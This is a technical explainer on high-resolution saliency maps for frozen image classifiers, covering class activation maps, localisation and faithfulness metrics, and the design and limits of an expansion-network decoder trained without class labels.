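# High-resolution saliency maps from decoders attached to frozen classifiers and trained without class labels

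## Why a classifier's saliency maps are coarse, and how maps are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "pneumonia". A saliency map is an overlay that gives each pixel of the picture a number for its importance to the network's output. People use these maps to check, for example, whether a network that labels a chest X-ray "pneumonia" relied on the lungs or on a scanner mark in the corner. Many of the most common maps come from the last layers of the network, where a 224×224 image has often shrunk to a 7×7 grid. A grid that small can show roughly where the evidence is, but not its outline.

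One way to get finer maps is to freeze the classifier, meaning its weights stay fixed, and train a separate network, called a decoder, to turn the small grid into an output at or near the size of the image. Tagaris, Sdraka and Stafylopatis (2019), in *High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping*, trained such a decoder without class labels by making it reproduce the input image, and named it an expansion network. Other decoders learn to reproduce the classifier's features at a finer resolution, and some are trained with class labels. Comparing these decoders requires knowing why the maps are coarse and what the published scores measure.

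### From 224 pixels to 7 cells

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. A layer with 512 filters has 512 feature maps, one per channel. Filters in the first layers match edges and patches of colour. Later layers take the feature maps of earlier layers as input, so their filters can match larger patterns, such as an eye, a wheel or a patch of fur.

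The grids shrink between layers. Pooling replaces each small block of cells, usually 2×2, with its maximum or mean, and a convolution with a stride of two has a similar effect because its filter moves two positions at a time. Shrinking saves computation and lets a filter of fixed size cover more of the picture. A standard ResNet halves the grid five times, from 224 cells per side to 112, 56, 28, 14 and then 7. The downscale factor, the number of input pixels per side that one cell represents, is therefore 2⁵ = 32.

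Each cell of the final grid then covers a patch of 32×32 pixels, as Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021), in *F-CAM*, point out in their case for a trained decoder. That is one number for 1,024 pixels, and 49 numbers for the whole image. A lung nodule that fills half a percent of the picture takes up about 250 pixels, or a quarter of one cell. (The value in a cell depends on a wider region still, since the filters at every layer reach past the edges of the block beneath them.)

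The last layer has many channels (2,048 in ResNet50, a widely used member of the family). Although each channel's map is tiny, some information about fine detail may survive across the channels. A decoder might recover it, but the usual saliency map cannot because it combines all the channels into one grid.

### Class activation maps

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping, which applies to networks that end in global average pooling. In such a network, the last convolutional layer produces feature maps, and the pooling step replaces each map with its mean. For each class, the output layer multiplies these means by that class's weights and adds the products to get the class score.

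A class activation map (CAM) uses the same weights and skips the averaging:

M_c(i,j) = Σ_k w_ck · f_k(i,j)

Here f_k(i,j) is the value of channel k at row i and column j, and w_ck is the output weight that connects channel k to class c. Averaging and weighted summing can be done in either order, so the mean of M_c over all cells equals the class score, apart from a constant bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes the same network as a patch classifier that scores every cell for every class and then averages the scores. Although a CAM is coarse, it accounts for the whole class score cell by cell, which few sharper maps do.

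For example, suppose a network has a 2×2 final grid and two channels. Channel 1 matches pointed ears and channel 2 matches a long muzzle. The class "cat" has weights 2 and −1 for the two channels, and the class "dog" has weights −1 and 3. The picture shows a cat at the top left and a dog at the bottom right.

| Cell | f_1 (ears) | f_2 (muzzle) | M_cat = 2f_1 − f_2 | M_dog = −f_1 + 3f_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
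| Top left | 3 | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Both columns on the right use the same features with different weights. The cat map peaks at the top left and the dog map at the bottom right, although both classes score 1.25. A map that changes with the class being explained is class-specific. This property comes entirely from the weights w_ck, because the feature maps f_k are the same for every class. Anything a decoder computes from them is also the same for every class until class weights or another class signal is added.

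Many later methods keep the weighted sum but compute the weights differently. Grad-CAM, the best known, weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel's cells. This gives the CAM weights, up to a constant factor, on networks that end in global average pooling, and it also works on networks that don't. Most of these methods also set negative cells to zero, which would erase the −3 and the −2 in the example.

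### What interpolation adds

To lay a 7×7 map over a 224×224 image, software has to enlarge it, and the usual tool is bilinear interpolation. Each pixel falls between four cell centres and receives a weighted mean of their four values, with more weight for the nearer ones. If a pixel lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down, its value is

(1−a)(1−b)·v_1 + a(1−b)·v_2 + (1−a)b·v_3 + ab·v_4

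where v_1 and v_2 are the upper cells, left and right, and v_3 and v_4 the lower ones. Halfway between the top two cells of the cat map above, the value is (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5.

The enlarged map is smooth and looks much better than a grid of blocks, but it holds no new information because the formula uses only the coarse values and the pixel's position. Two photographs with the same 7×7 map get the same enlarged map, even if the object's edge runs through the middle of a cell in one and along the cell's border in the other. Belharbi and colleagues likewise object that interpolation leaves out colour, texture and shape, and they blame it for blobs with inaccurate boundaries.

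Enlarging the feature maps before applying the class weights produces the same blurred CAM as enlarging afterwards, because both steps are linear. To add detail, a decoder must do something other than interpolate. The detail must come from the many channels of the last layer, from earlier layers of the classifier, or from what the decoder learned in training.

### Why not build a classifier with larger maps?

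Tagaris and colleagues describe a trade-off between the detail of a CAM and the accuracy of the classifier. A network that shrinks the image less has larger feature maps, which give a more detailed CAM. But global average pooling reduces each feature map to a single number, which loses more information when the map is large, so the network classifies worse. They kept the small maps to preserve accuracy and added resolution afterwards.

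Zhou and colleagues had already published figures that fit this account. They removed several convolutional layers from GoogLeNet, a standard classifier of the time, to enlarge its last feature maps, then added a new convolutional layer and retrained the network. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, while the localisation error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%. Misclassified images also count as localisation errors, so the fall in that error understates the improvement in localisation. Among correctly classified images, the share with an accurate enough box rose from about 59% to about 67%.

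The three-point drop in accuracy may not be due to pooling alone, because the altered network also had fewer of its original layers, which could hurt classification by itself. The kind of pooling also affects the map. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum, localisation error was 57.78%, with similar classification accuracy. Their explanation is that a maximum depends only on the strongest cell, so training does not strengthen the network's response to the rest of the object.

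Larger maps are not necessarily more accurate. *High resolution weakly supervised localization architectures for medical images* (2020) tested segmentation architectures, which have large feature maps by design, on medical images with only image-level labels. Their CAMs were no more accurate. The experiments suggested that the main causes were global average pooling and group normalisation, which rescales the values in groups of channels.

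Intermediate map sizes are common. Dilated networks, which spread their filters out instead of shrinking the grid, produce 28×28 maps for a 224×224 image, as did the classifiers in Belharbi and colleagues' experiments. That is a downscale factor of 8, so each cell covers 64 pixels. A decoder on a frozen classifier can produce a sharper map without changing the classifier's accuracy, because the classifier's weights stay fixed. Whether the sharper map still describes that classifier depends on what the map is for.

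### Covering the object and explaining the decision

Saliency maps are scored on two properties that are easy to confuse. Localisation is how well a map covers the labelled object, measured against boxes or masks that people have drawn. Faithfulness is how well it shows what the classifier relied on, measured by changing the image and observing the output. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) warned that localisation error does not necessarily reflect the factors behind a network's decision, so they proposed separate measures.

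Choe and colleagues illustrate the gap with photographs of ducks, which contain a lot of water and very little duck's foot. A patch of water can therefore be better evidence for the class "duck" than a patch that shows a foot. If a map gives every patch its exact probability of belonging to a duck picture, no threshold will separate duck from background, because some background patches score higher than some duck patches. More generally, they prove that a threshold can separate foreground from background perfectly only if every foreground cue is at least as strong as every background cue. If a classifier has learned to use the water, a faithful map highlights the water and gets a poor localisation score.

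Conversely, a program that outlines the most prominent object in any photograph would localise well but reveal nothing about the classifier, which it never uses. This is the main concern with decoders, because a network trained on image content learns where edges are, and maps that follow edges tend to look right.

### Measuring localisation

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced two measures that are now common. Both first rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. To keep classification errors out of the score, both use the map for the correct class even when the classifier predicted another.

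MaxBoxAcc is for datasets where people have drawn boxes. Choose a threshold τ, keep the pixels whose value is at least τ, find the largest connected region among them and draw the tightest box around it. Compare this box with the human one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The image counts as a hit if the IoU is at least 0.5. With N images,

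MaxBoxAcc = max over τ of (number of images with IoU ≥ 0.5) / N

MaxBoxAcc takes the maximum over thresholds because the best threshold varies widely with the network and the data. Zhou and colleagues had used a fixed threshold of 20% of the map's peak, which can arbitrarily favour one method over another. A later version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the result over IoU limits of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and considers the boxes around all connected regions instead of only the largest.

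MaxBoxAcc can stay high for maps with no usable outline, because a box can count as a hit without fitting the object closely. Suppose the true box is 112×112 pixels and a coarse map gives a 144×144 box that contains it, which is one 32-pixel cell too wide and too tall. The IoU is 12,544/20,736, or 0.60, so the image counts as a hit, though it would fail the 0.7 threshold in the second version of the metric.

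Pixel average precision (PxAP) needs masks, which mark every pixel of the object. At each threshold, precision P is the share of the selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall R is the share of the object's pixels that the threshold selects. Both pool the pixels of all the test images. Moving from the strictest threshold to the loosest,

PxAP = Σ_l P_l · (R_l − R_(l−1))

PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so no one has to choose a threshold. For an object of ten pixels, a strict threshold might select four pixels, all on the object, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4. A loose one might select twenty pixels, including all ten of the object's, for a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. With only these two thresholds, PxAP is 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Papers usually report it as a percentage. Every misplaced pixel lowers the score, so PxAP is far more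 sensitive to resolution than a box score.

A simulation in the supplement to *F-CAM* tests how sensitive PxAP is to map resolution. Belharbi and colleagues took the true object masks of OpenImages, a photograph collection with pixel-level annotation, and shrank each by a factor z, up to the 32 of a standard ResNet. They used these small masks in place of a classifier's maps, enlarged them to 224×224 with bilinear interpolation, and computed PxAP against the original masks. Although the maps were as good as coarse maps of those objects could reasonably be, their scores fell short of perfect, and small factors did better than large ones. Belharbi and colleagues call low resolution a major bottleneck and interpret the score at each factor as an upper bound on pixel-level localisation.

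The loss comes from averaging within each cell. A bird's leg three pixels wide that runs the full height of a 32-by-32-pixel cell fills 3/32 of it, so the cell's average is about 0.09. Enlarging the map spreads that low value smoothly across the cell's whole width, so any threshold low enough to include the leg also includes background on both sides.

"Upper bound" is slightly too strong, because a shrunken mask is not necessarily the best possible 7×7 map. Tuning the 49 values could make the enlarged map match the original mask a little better. The result is still a convincing estimate of the upper limit, and it justifies looking for something better than interpolation. It doesn't show how much of a real CAM's error is due to resolution, since a real CAM may also highlight the wrong part of the picture. It also concerns only outlines, so it has no bearing on faithfulness.

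### Measuring faithfulness

The two measures that Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced both hide part of the image and run the classifier again. They enlarge the saliency map to image size and multiply it with the image pixel by pixel, so that regions with high values stay visible and the rest goes dark. Let Y_n be the classifier's confidence in a class for the full image n, and O_n its confidence for the darkened version. Average drop is the mean percentage loss:

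Average drop = (100/N) · Σ_n max(0, Y_n − O_n) / Y_n

If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop for that image is 50%. If it rises, the drop counts as zero. Lower is better, on the reasoning that a good map keeps what the classifier needs. Average increase in confidence is the percentage of images where hiding the rest actually helped:

Average increase = 100 · (number of images with O_n > Y_n) / N

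Higher is better here. A rise can happen when the surroundings were distracting.

On ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues' proposed method, Grad-CAM++, had an average drop of 36.84%, against 46.56% for Grad-CAM, and an average increase of 17.05%, against 13.42%. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller photograph collection, Grad-CAM++ had the better average drop (19.53% against 28.54%), but Grad-CAM had the better average increase (21.43% against 18.96%). Chattopadhyay and colleagues count this as a further win for Grad-CAM++, which is too favorable a reading of a mixed result.

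A worse problem is that average drop and average increase can rate a useless map above genuine ones. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless map with the value 1 everywhere except for a single zero in the top-left corner. Multiplying an image by this map changes almost nothing, so the classifier's confidence barely moves. On VGG-16, another standard classifier, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% and an average increase of 45.51%, compared with 26.13% and 24.75% for Score-CAM, the best genuine method tested on that network.

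Fake-CAM did badly on deletion, which removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and measures how fast the class score falls. It scored 32.87 on VGG-16, while the genuine methods all scored below 12 (lower is better). Average drop and average increase don't account for how much of the image a map leaves visible, so enlarging a map can improve both scores.

That matters when the compared maps differ in resolution. A blurred 7×7 map leaves a halo of background around the object, which the classifier may well use. A sharp map removes that background, so it can have a larger drop even if its outline is better. When a decoder fills in the whole object where the CAM had marked only the head, the drop is smaller because the map keeps more of the image. Average drop is therefore a fair comparison only between maps that keep about the same share of the image.

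## Building and training an expansion network on a frozen classifier

Tagaris and colleagues compute the coarse CAM, run the decoder, and then use standard image-processing steps to merge the two outputs into what they call a refined CAM. They presented the method on a poster at ICIP 2019, an image-processing conference. The poster lists the steps in order and illustrates them on one photograph, but it gives no localisation scores, so it doesn't measure how much the refined maps improve on enlarged CAMs. It also doesn't specify the layer sizes, the training loss or the thresholds, so anyone who rebuilds the network has to choose them.

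### Training and freezing the classifier

The classifier is a DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the feature maps of all earlier layers in its block. Tagaris and colleagues trained it on the 398 animal classes of ImageNet, many of which are very similar, such as tabby, tiger, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian cats. This similarity makes the maps harder to get right, because a map that covers the whole cat can't show why the network chose "tiger cat" over "tabby cat". The researchers used class labels to train the classifier but not the decoder.

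The trade-off between map size and accuracy that guided Tagaris and colleagues does not always hold. In *Dilated Residual Networks* (2017), dilated networks classified images more accurately than the original ResNets, even though their maps were larger. Someone free to choose the classifier could start with a dilated one, whose 28×28 maps need three doublings to reach image size instead of five. The case for a decoder is stronger when nobody wants to replace a classifier already in use.

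DenseNet contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using a running mean and variance. Common software keeps updating these values during training even when the weights are frozen, so the builder has to fix them too, usually by switching the classifier to evaluation mode. To check that the classifier is frozen, the builder can compare its class scores for a few images before and after training the decoder. The scores should be identical.

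### A decoder that mirrors the classifier

The expansion network takes the output of the classifier's final convolutional layer and works backward through the classifier's stages, doubling the feature map's height and width wherever the classifier halved them. Skip connections also pass features from the classifier's earlier layers to the expansion network.

This example uses DenseNet-121, a small standard version of DenseNet, as the frozen classifier. It turns a 224×224 image into 1,024 feature maps of 7×7 cells. The decoder has the same channel counts that Belharbi and colleagues used on ResNet50: 256, 128, 64, 32 and 16. Each step doubles the grid's height and width, appends the classifier's features of the same size and applies a 3×3 convolution.

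| Step | Grid after doubling | Channels from the skip connection | Channels into the convolution | Channels out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14×14 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 256 |
| 2 | 28×28 | 512 | 768 | 128 |
| 3 | 56×56 | 256 | 384 | 64 |
| 4 | 112×112 | 64 | 128 | 32 |
| 5 | 224×224 | none | 32 | 16 |
| Output | 224×224 | none | 16 | 3 |

The three output channels are the red, green and blue of the reconstructed image. A 3×3 convolution has nine weights for every pair of input and output channels, so this decoder has about 5.9 million weights, 4.7 million of them in the first step. Adding a 1×1 convolution to first reduce the 2,048 channels to 512 would cut the number of weights in that step by more than half. For comparison, Belharbi and colleagues report about 9 million parameters for their ResNet50 decoder, which is attached to a classifier with about 24 million.

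The last feature maps hold 7 × 7 × 1,024 = 50,176 numbers, exactly a third of the 150,528 in the colour image. The classifier was also trained to tell classes apart, which doesn't require preserving details irrelevant to that task. A decoder that receives only the last layer therefore has to fill in much of the picture from what it learned about typical images.

### Doubling the grid without a checkerboard

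The most common way to double a grid is a transposed convolution, which inserts zeros between the cells and then applies an ordinary convolution. Its weakness is that the filter overlaps the original cells unevenly. Wojna, Ferrari and colleagues explain this in *The Devil is in the Decoder* (2017), citing earlier work by Odena and colleagues. For example, if every cell in a row has the value 1 and the filter has three weights, also all 1, the filter covers two of the original cells at some positions and only one at others after the zeros are inserted. The output therefore alternates 2, 1, 2, 1 even though the input was uniform. In two dimensions this produces a checkerboard.

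A filter four cells wide covers two original cells at every position, except at the borders. The decoder in *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) uses such filters to go from 14×14 to 224×224 in four doublings. The filter width removes the uneven overlap, but the pattern can still appear. On a flat input, the output alternates between the sum of the first and third weights and the sum of the second and fourth, unless training makes those sums equal.

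The alternative is to enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation and then convolve, so that every output cell is computed the same way. This uses as many weights as a transposed convolution but takes four times as many operations, because the convolution runs on a grid with four times as many cells. Wojna and colleagues propose bilinear additive upsampling, which sums every four consecutive channels after enlarging them. This leaves the convolution a quarter as many input channels, so it takes about as many operations as a transposed one.

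They measured the artefacts on a network that predicts each pixel's distance from the camera. On smooth surfaces, they took runs of three adjacent pixels where the true distance steadily rises or falls, and counted how often the predicted distance did not. The table gives the failure rate for runs across and down the image, based on about 27 million runs per experiment. A residual connection here adds an enlarged copy of a layer's input to its output.

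| Method of doubling | Plain | With skip connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed convolution | 27.6% / 24.8% | 30.6% / 23.5% | 23.1% / 21.9% |
| Bilinear, then convolution | 14.3% / 14.6% | 19.5% / 19.5% | 14.7% / 14.8% |
| Bilinear additive, then convolution | 14.8% / 15.2% | 19.0% / 17.7% | 14.7% / 15.0% |

The methods barely differed in the accuracy of the predicted distances. On super-resolution, which is closer to an expansion network's task because the output is a picture, only the transposed variants did well without residual connections, but all the methods did well once these were added. Wojna and colleagues recommend bilinear additive upsampling with residual connections, which seems a sensible default for an expansion network too.

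Artefacts matter more here than in most uses of a decoder, because the next stage detects edges with a Sobel filter. The filter compares the pixels on either side of a point, so it cancels a regular pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. Earlier doublings leave coarser patterns, which repeat every four or eight pixels and can produce false outlines.

### Skip connections

A network loses detail as it shrinks its grids. *Patch Correspondences for Interpreting Pixel-level CNNs* (2017) reconstructed input images from different layers of networks that first shrink an image and then enlarge it, and the reconstructions got worse towards the narrowest point. Its method matched patches against the training set instead of training a decoder, but skip connections address the same loss of detail. Belharbi and colleagues also favour skip connections, citing earlier work in which networks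 of this shape captured much of the low-level structure of images, such as colour and texture, and were good at sharpening and repairing pictures.

When Wojna and colleagues trained networks to trace object outlines, plain decoders needed skip connections to do well, but several decoders with residual connections did well without skip connections.

The drawback of skip connections is that they let the decoder bypass the classifier's later layers. In the DenseNet-121 example, the earliest connection carries 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 numbers, more than five times as many as the image contains. A decoder could rebuild nearly the whole image from these, ignore the 7×7 features, and still reach a very low training loss. Its output would then depend on the image and the classifier's first filters, and hardly at all on the layers where the classifier distinguishes one class from another.

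A simple test for this shortcut is to replace the 7×7 features with those of another image, leave the skip connections as they are, and see how much the output changes. If it barely changes, the decoder is using the shortcut. Removing the earliest skip connections would make the shortcut less useful but would probably soften the edges.

A decoder doesn't have to mirror the classifier. In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018), the decoder takes the hidden layers just before each reduction in size, enlarges them to a common size and stacks them. A single 3×3 convolution then turns the stack into a mask. The network was trained to mask images, but the same design could be used to reconstruct them. With the five DenseNet-121 stages from the example, the stack would have 2,880 channels and the convolution about 78,000 weights, compared with 5.9 million for the mirrored decoder.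 One convolution can only form weighted sums of nearby features, so it would reconstruct the image less well, but it would have less capacity to add false detail.

### The training loop and the loss

Each training step passes an image through the frozen classifier, gives the resulting features to the decoder and compares the decoder's output with the original image. The error updates only the decoder's weights. Tagaris and colleagues liken this to an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, but with the first half already fixed. No step uses a label, so the decoder can also train on unlabelled images. A hospital with a thousand labelled scans and a hundred thousand unlabelled ones could use all of them to train the decoder.

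The poster doesn't name the loss. The obvious choice is the mean squared error over all N = 150,528 values in the image:

L = (1/N) · Σ_n (x̂_n − x_n)²

where x_n is a value in the original and x̂_n the decoder's version of it. Squared error blurs anything the features leave uncertain. Suppose they show that an edge runs near a pixel but not on which side, so that the pixel is white (1) with probability 0.6 and black (0) with probability 0.4. The output with the lowest expected squared error is 0.6, a grey that is wrong in both cases. Mean absolute error favours the likelier value, 1, and so keeps edges crisper. Wojna and colleagues used absolute error for colouring images and squared error for super-resolution. With skip connections the choice matters less, since the early features usually settle where the edge is.

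A perceptual loss compares two images using the features a trained network computes from them instead of their pixels. It tolerates small shifts and tends to produce sharper texture, but some of that texture may not be in the original. In a map meant to show an accurate outline, an invented edge is probably worse than a blurred one.

Another option is to train the decoder through the classifier. *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* feeds the decoder's output into a frozen classifier and uses only the classification error as the loss. It omits pixel and perceptual terms so that the decoder keeps the information the classifier uses and is less likely to keep other visual detail. This ties the output more closely to the decision, but it requires class labels. The output also need not resemble the photograph, so its edges may not follow the object's. A pixel loss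 is better suited to the post-processing that Tagaris and colleagues use.

### Combining the reconstruction with the CAM

Tagaris and colleagues call the decoder's output a high-resolution CAM, although it has lost the coarse CAM's ability to locate the object, which they attribute to training without class labels. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* had already raised a similar objection to methods that reconstruct images from a network's features, namely that they show what the features preserve without showing how much each part matters. The post-processing therefore takes the location from the coarse CAM and the outline from the decoder:

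1. Find the CAM's focal points and extract a region of interest.
2. Blur the decoder's output and apply a Sobel filter to get a map of edges.
3. Grow a region on the edge map, using starting points and thresholds from the CAM.
4. Fill small holes in the region and combine it with the enlarged CAM.

A small constructed example shows how these steps interact. In a grey picture of 9×9 pixels, a pale cat with a brightness of 8 fills columns 1 to 6 of rows 3 to 9. The rest is a dark rug with a brightness of 2. One pixel of the cat, in row 6 and column 3, is an eye and also has a brightness of 2. Assume that the decoder reproduces the picture perfectly (so the picture itself would serve just as well). The coarse CAM for "cat" has 3×3 cells, each covering 3×3 pixels:

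| | Columns 1–3 | Columns 4–6 | Columns 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rows 4–6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Rows 7–9 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The highest cell is at the bottom left, so the focal point is its centre, row 8 and column 2. If the region of interest is every cell with a value of at least 3.6, which is 40% of the peak, it contains the four cells at the lower left and the one at the bottom right, which lies entirely on the rug.

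The Sobel filter adds up the three pixels to the right of a point with weights 1, 2 and 1, and subtracts the same sum for the three on the left. It does the same for the pixels below and above. The sum of the two absolute differences is a common measure of edge strength. With the border pixels repeated outside the picture, and no blur for now, the result is:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
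|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 36 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
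| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Region growing starts at the focal point and repeatedly adds neighbours above, below, left and right whose edge strength is within a limit of 10. It spreads along rows 8 and 9, up columns 1 and 5 and across row 4. It stops at the pixels of strength 24 around the cat and goes around the ring of 12s that surrounds the eye. The eye pixel has a strength of 0, but growth can't reach it through the ring. The region then has 21 pixels, and filling the enclosed hole adds 9 more.

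Those 30 pixels all lie on the cat, which covers 42 pixels. The missing 12 form a one-pixel rim along the cat's outline, because the Sobel filter responds on both sides of an edge. This rim hardly matters in a 224×224 image. Widening the region by a pixel would recover it, though the poster doesn't list this step.

Blurring the example first, by replacing each pixel with the mean of the 3×3 block around it, would cut the edge strength around the eye from 12 to at most 4, so no hole would form. The peak strength along the cat's straight right side would fall only from 24 to 16, still well above the limit. The blur comes first because it suppresses small spots much more than long outlines. Too much blur would also weaken the outlines and merge thin parts such as whiskers or tails into the background.

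The poster doesn't specify how the region and the enlarged CAM are combined. The simplest way is to keep the CAM's values inside the region and set everything else to zero. The focal point then keeps its value of 9, while the pixel on the rug at row 8, column 8 drops from 4 to 0. With this rule, the refined map has a sharp outline, but the values inside it are still the smooth, interpolated ones from the enlarged CAM, so the decoder adds no information about which parts of the cat mattered most.

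### When the region leaks

Suppose the rug to the right of the cat, in columns 7 to 9 of rows 3 to 9, is replaced with a pale cushion that has a brightness of 7. The brightness then changes by only 1 between cat and cushion, instead of 6, so the border's edge strength in rows 4 to 9 is 4. This is below the limit of 10, so the growing region crosses the border.

The region first takes in column 6, which belongs to the cat, and then spreads over the cushion. If growth has to stay inside the region of interest, it stops after filling the bottom-right cell. Once the hole is filled, the region has 45 pixels, 9 of which are cushion. Without that restriction, it would spread to the right edge of the picture, and 18 of its 54 pixels would be cushion. The region of interest limits the spread, but only to the nearest edge of a coarse cell. With a real 7×7 CAM, the region could still include a strip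 of background up to 32 pixels wide.

The cushion pixel in row 8 and column 8 keeps its value of 4 in the refined map. A plain enlarged CAM would have the same value there, but viewers could tell from its blur not to trust the outline. The refined map instead has a crisp border that includes part of the cushion.

Lowering the limit to 3 would stop the region from leaking into the cushion, but it would also stop the region at the first stripe in the cat's coat, because a stripe one step darker than the fur around it also produces an edge strength of 4. No single limit on edge strength works for an object whose internal markings contrast as much as its border does, and striped animals on similar backgrounds are not rare among 398 animal classes.

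Growing can also start in the wrong place. If the CAM peaks on the rug, the procedure will outline the rug. This could be useful, since it might reveal that the classifier relies on the background. But when the CAM has a strong peak on the cat and a weaker one on the rug, growing a region from the cat alone sets the map to zero on the rug and removes the evidence of that reliance.

### Objections to the post-processing and the retraining

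Belharbi and colleagues, who later built their own decoder with guidance from class labels, acknowledge that the expansion network gives high-resolution maps but object that it still needs several post-processing steps. The example suggests that this is a serious problem, because someone has to choose the amount of blur, the rule for focal points, the size of the region of interest, the growth limit, the largest hole to fill and the way to merge the maps. The decoder's training sets none of these, and a choice that works for a white cat on a dark rug fails on a pale cushion. When a refined map looks wrong, it can also be hard to tell whether the classifier's CAM, the reconstruction or one of these settings caused the problem.

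Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, criticized the expansion network because it must be trained separately for each classifier it explains. They also noted that it then existed only for DenseNet and a set of ImageNet animals. Their method combines feature maps from several layers and needs no decoder. Ha, Franchi and colleagues (2018), in *Segmentation and Shape Extraction from Convolutional Neural Networks*, had also aimed for high-resolution maps from an already trained classifier, using a multi-scale extension of the CAM.

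A decoder learns what each channel of one classifier represents, and those channels have no fixed meaning across networks. Even the same architecture, retrained from a different random start, will usually arrange its features differently, so an updated classifier needs a new decoder. This is a burden for anyone comparing dozens of networks. It matters much less to a hospital that runs one classifier for years, because the decoder needs only one training run and no new labels.

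In the journal version of *Poly-cam*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2024) add that the decoder's design depends on the classifier's architecture and that it needs training for each dataset. They also describe the expansion network as trained on a segmentation task with supervision from CAMs. This contradicts the poster by Tagaris and colleagues, where the training target is the original image and the CAM is used only in post-processing. The difference affects what the decoder can learn, because only training on CAMs gives it information about the class.

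## What is lost when the decoder only reconstructs the image

Tagaris and colleagues say the expansion network loses localisation because it is trained without class labels. They don't develop the point in their poster, but it follows from the training loss, and no amount of extra data, training time or decoder capacity would restore localisation. Training the decoder well also creates a problem, because a decoder that reconstructs perfectly just outputs the photograph.

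### The same output for every class

Let z stand for the frozen classifier's features for an image x, and D(z) for the decoder's output. Training with squared error minimises the average of ‖x − D(z)‖² over the training images. The classifier discards some detail, so several images can share the same z. Write m(z) for the average of those images, weighted by how common each one is. Then, for any decoder,

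E[‖x − D(z)‖² | z] = E[‖x − m(z)‖² | z] + ‖m(z) − D(z)‖²

where E[… | z] is the average over images with features z. The decoder has no influence on the first term on the right. The second term is zero only when D(z) = m(z), so the best possible decoder outputs the average image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders of this kind on frozen features and call the average the expected pre-image. The grey value of 0.6 at the uncertain edge in the previous section is one pixel of such an average.

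The classifier affects m(z) by determining which images share the same features, and the choice of training photographs also affects it, but the class weights w_c do not appear in the formula. In the earlier picture of a cat and a dog, the same features gave the cat's CAM with weights 2 and −1 and the dog's CAM with weights −1 and 3. The decoder receives only the features, so it produces the same picture of both animals whichever class the user asks about.

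Swapping the weights of the two classes makes the classifier label every cat a dog and every dog a cat. The two CAMs change places, but the decoder's output stays the same, so it can't explain the classifier's answers.

Other reconstruction losses have the same problem. With absolute error the best output is the median of the possible images instead of their mean, but neither this loss nor a perceptual one involves a class. Nor can the builder apply the class weights afterwards. The output has only three channels, while DenseNet-121 has one class weight for each of its 1,024 feature channels. (A feature upsampler keeps all the channels, so the class weights still fit its output.)

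Class labels still affect the reconstruction indirectly, because the classifier learned its features from them. The reconstruction might therefore be sharper on parts that help to separate classes, such as a cat's face, than on parts that don't. Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret blur as a measure of how much variation the features ignore. A map of the reconstruction error could then show where the classifier keeps detail. But it would still cover all classes at once, and it would be hard to interpret. A clear sky, for example, has so little detail that it reconstructs well even if the classifier never uses it.

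### A perfect reconstruction is only the photograph

The post-processing runs a Sobel filter on the decoder's output to find edges. If every value in the reconstruction is within 0.01 of the original, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the edge strength at any point differs from that of the photograph by at most 0.12. This is because the combined weights of the two Sobel filters add up to 12 when their signs are ignored. By comparison, a straight border between black and white has a strength of 4. Blurring both pictures first can't increase the largest error, so the limit still holds. As training improves the reconstruction, its edge map approaches the one the same filter would produce from the photograph without a decoder.

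An easy control would therefore be to run the same post-processing on the photograph and compare the two refined maps. If they look alike, the decoder contributes nothing. The poster doesn't include this comparison. Edges from the photograph can still improve localisation, but an outline taken from those edges gives no information about the classifier.

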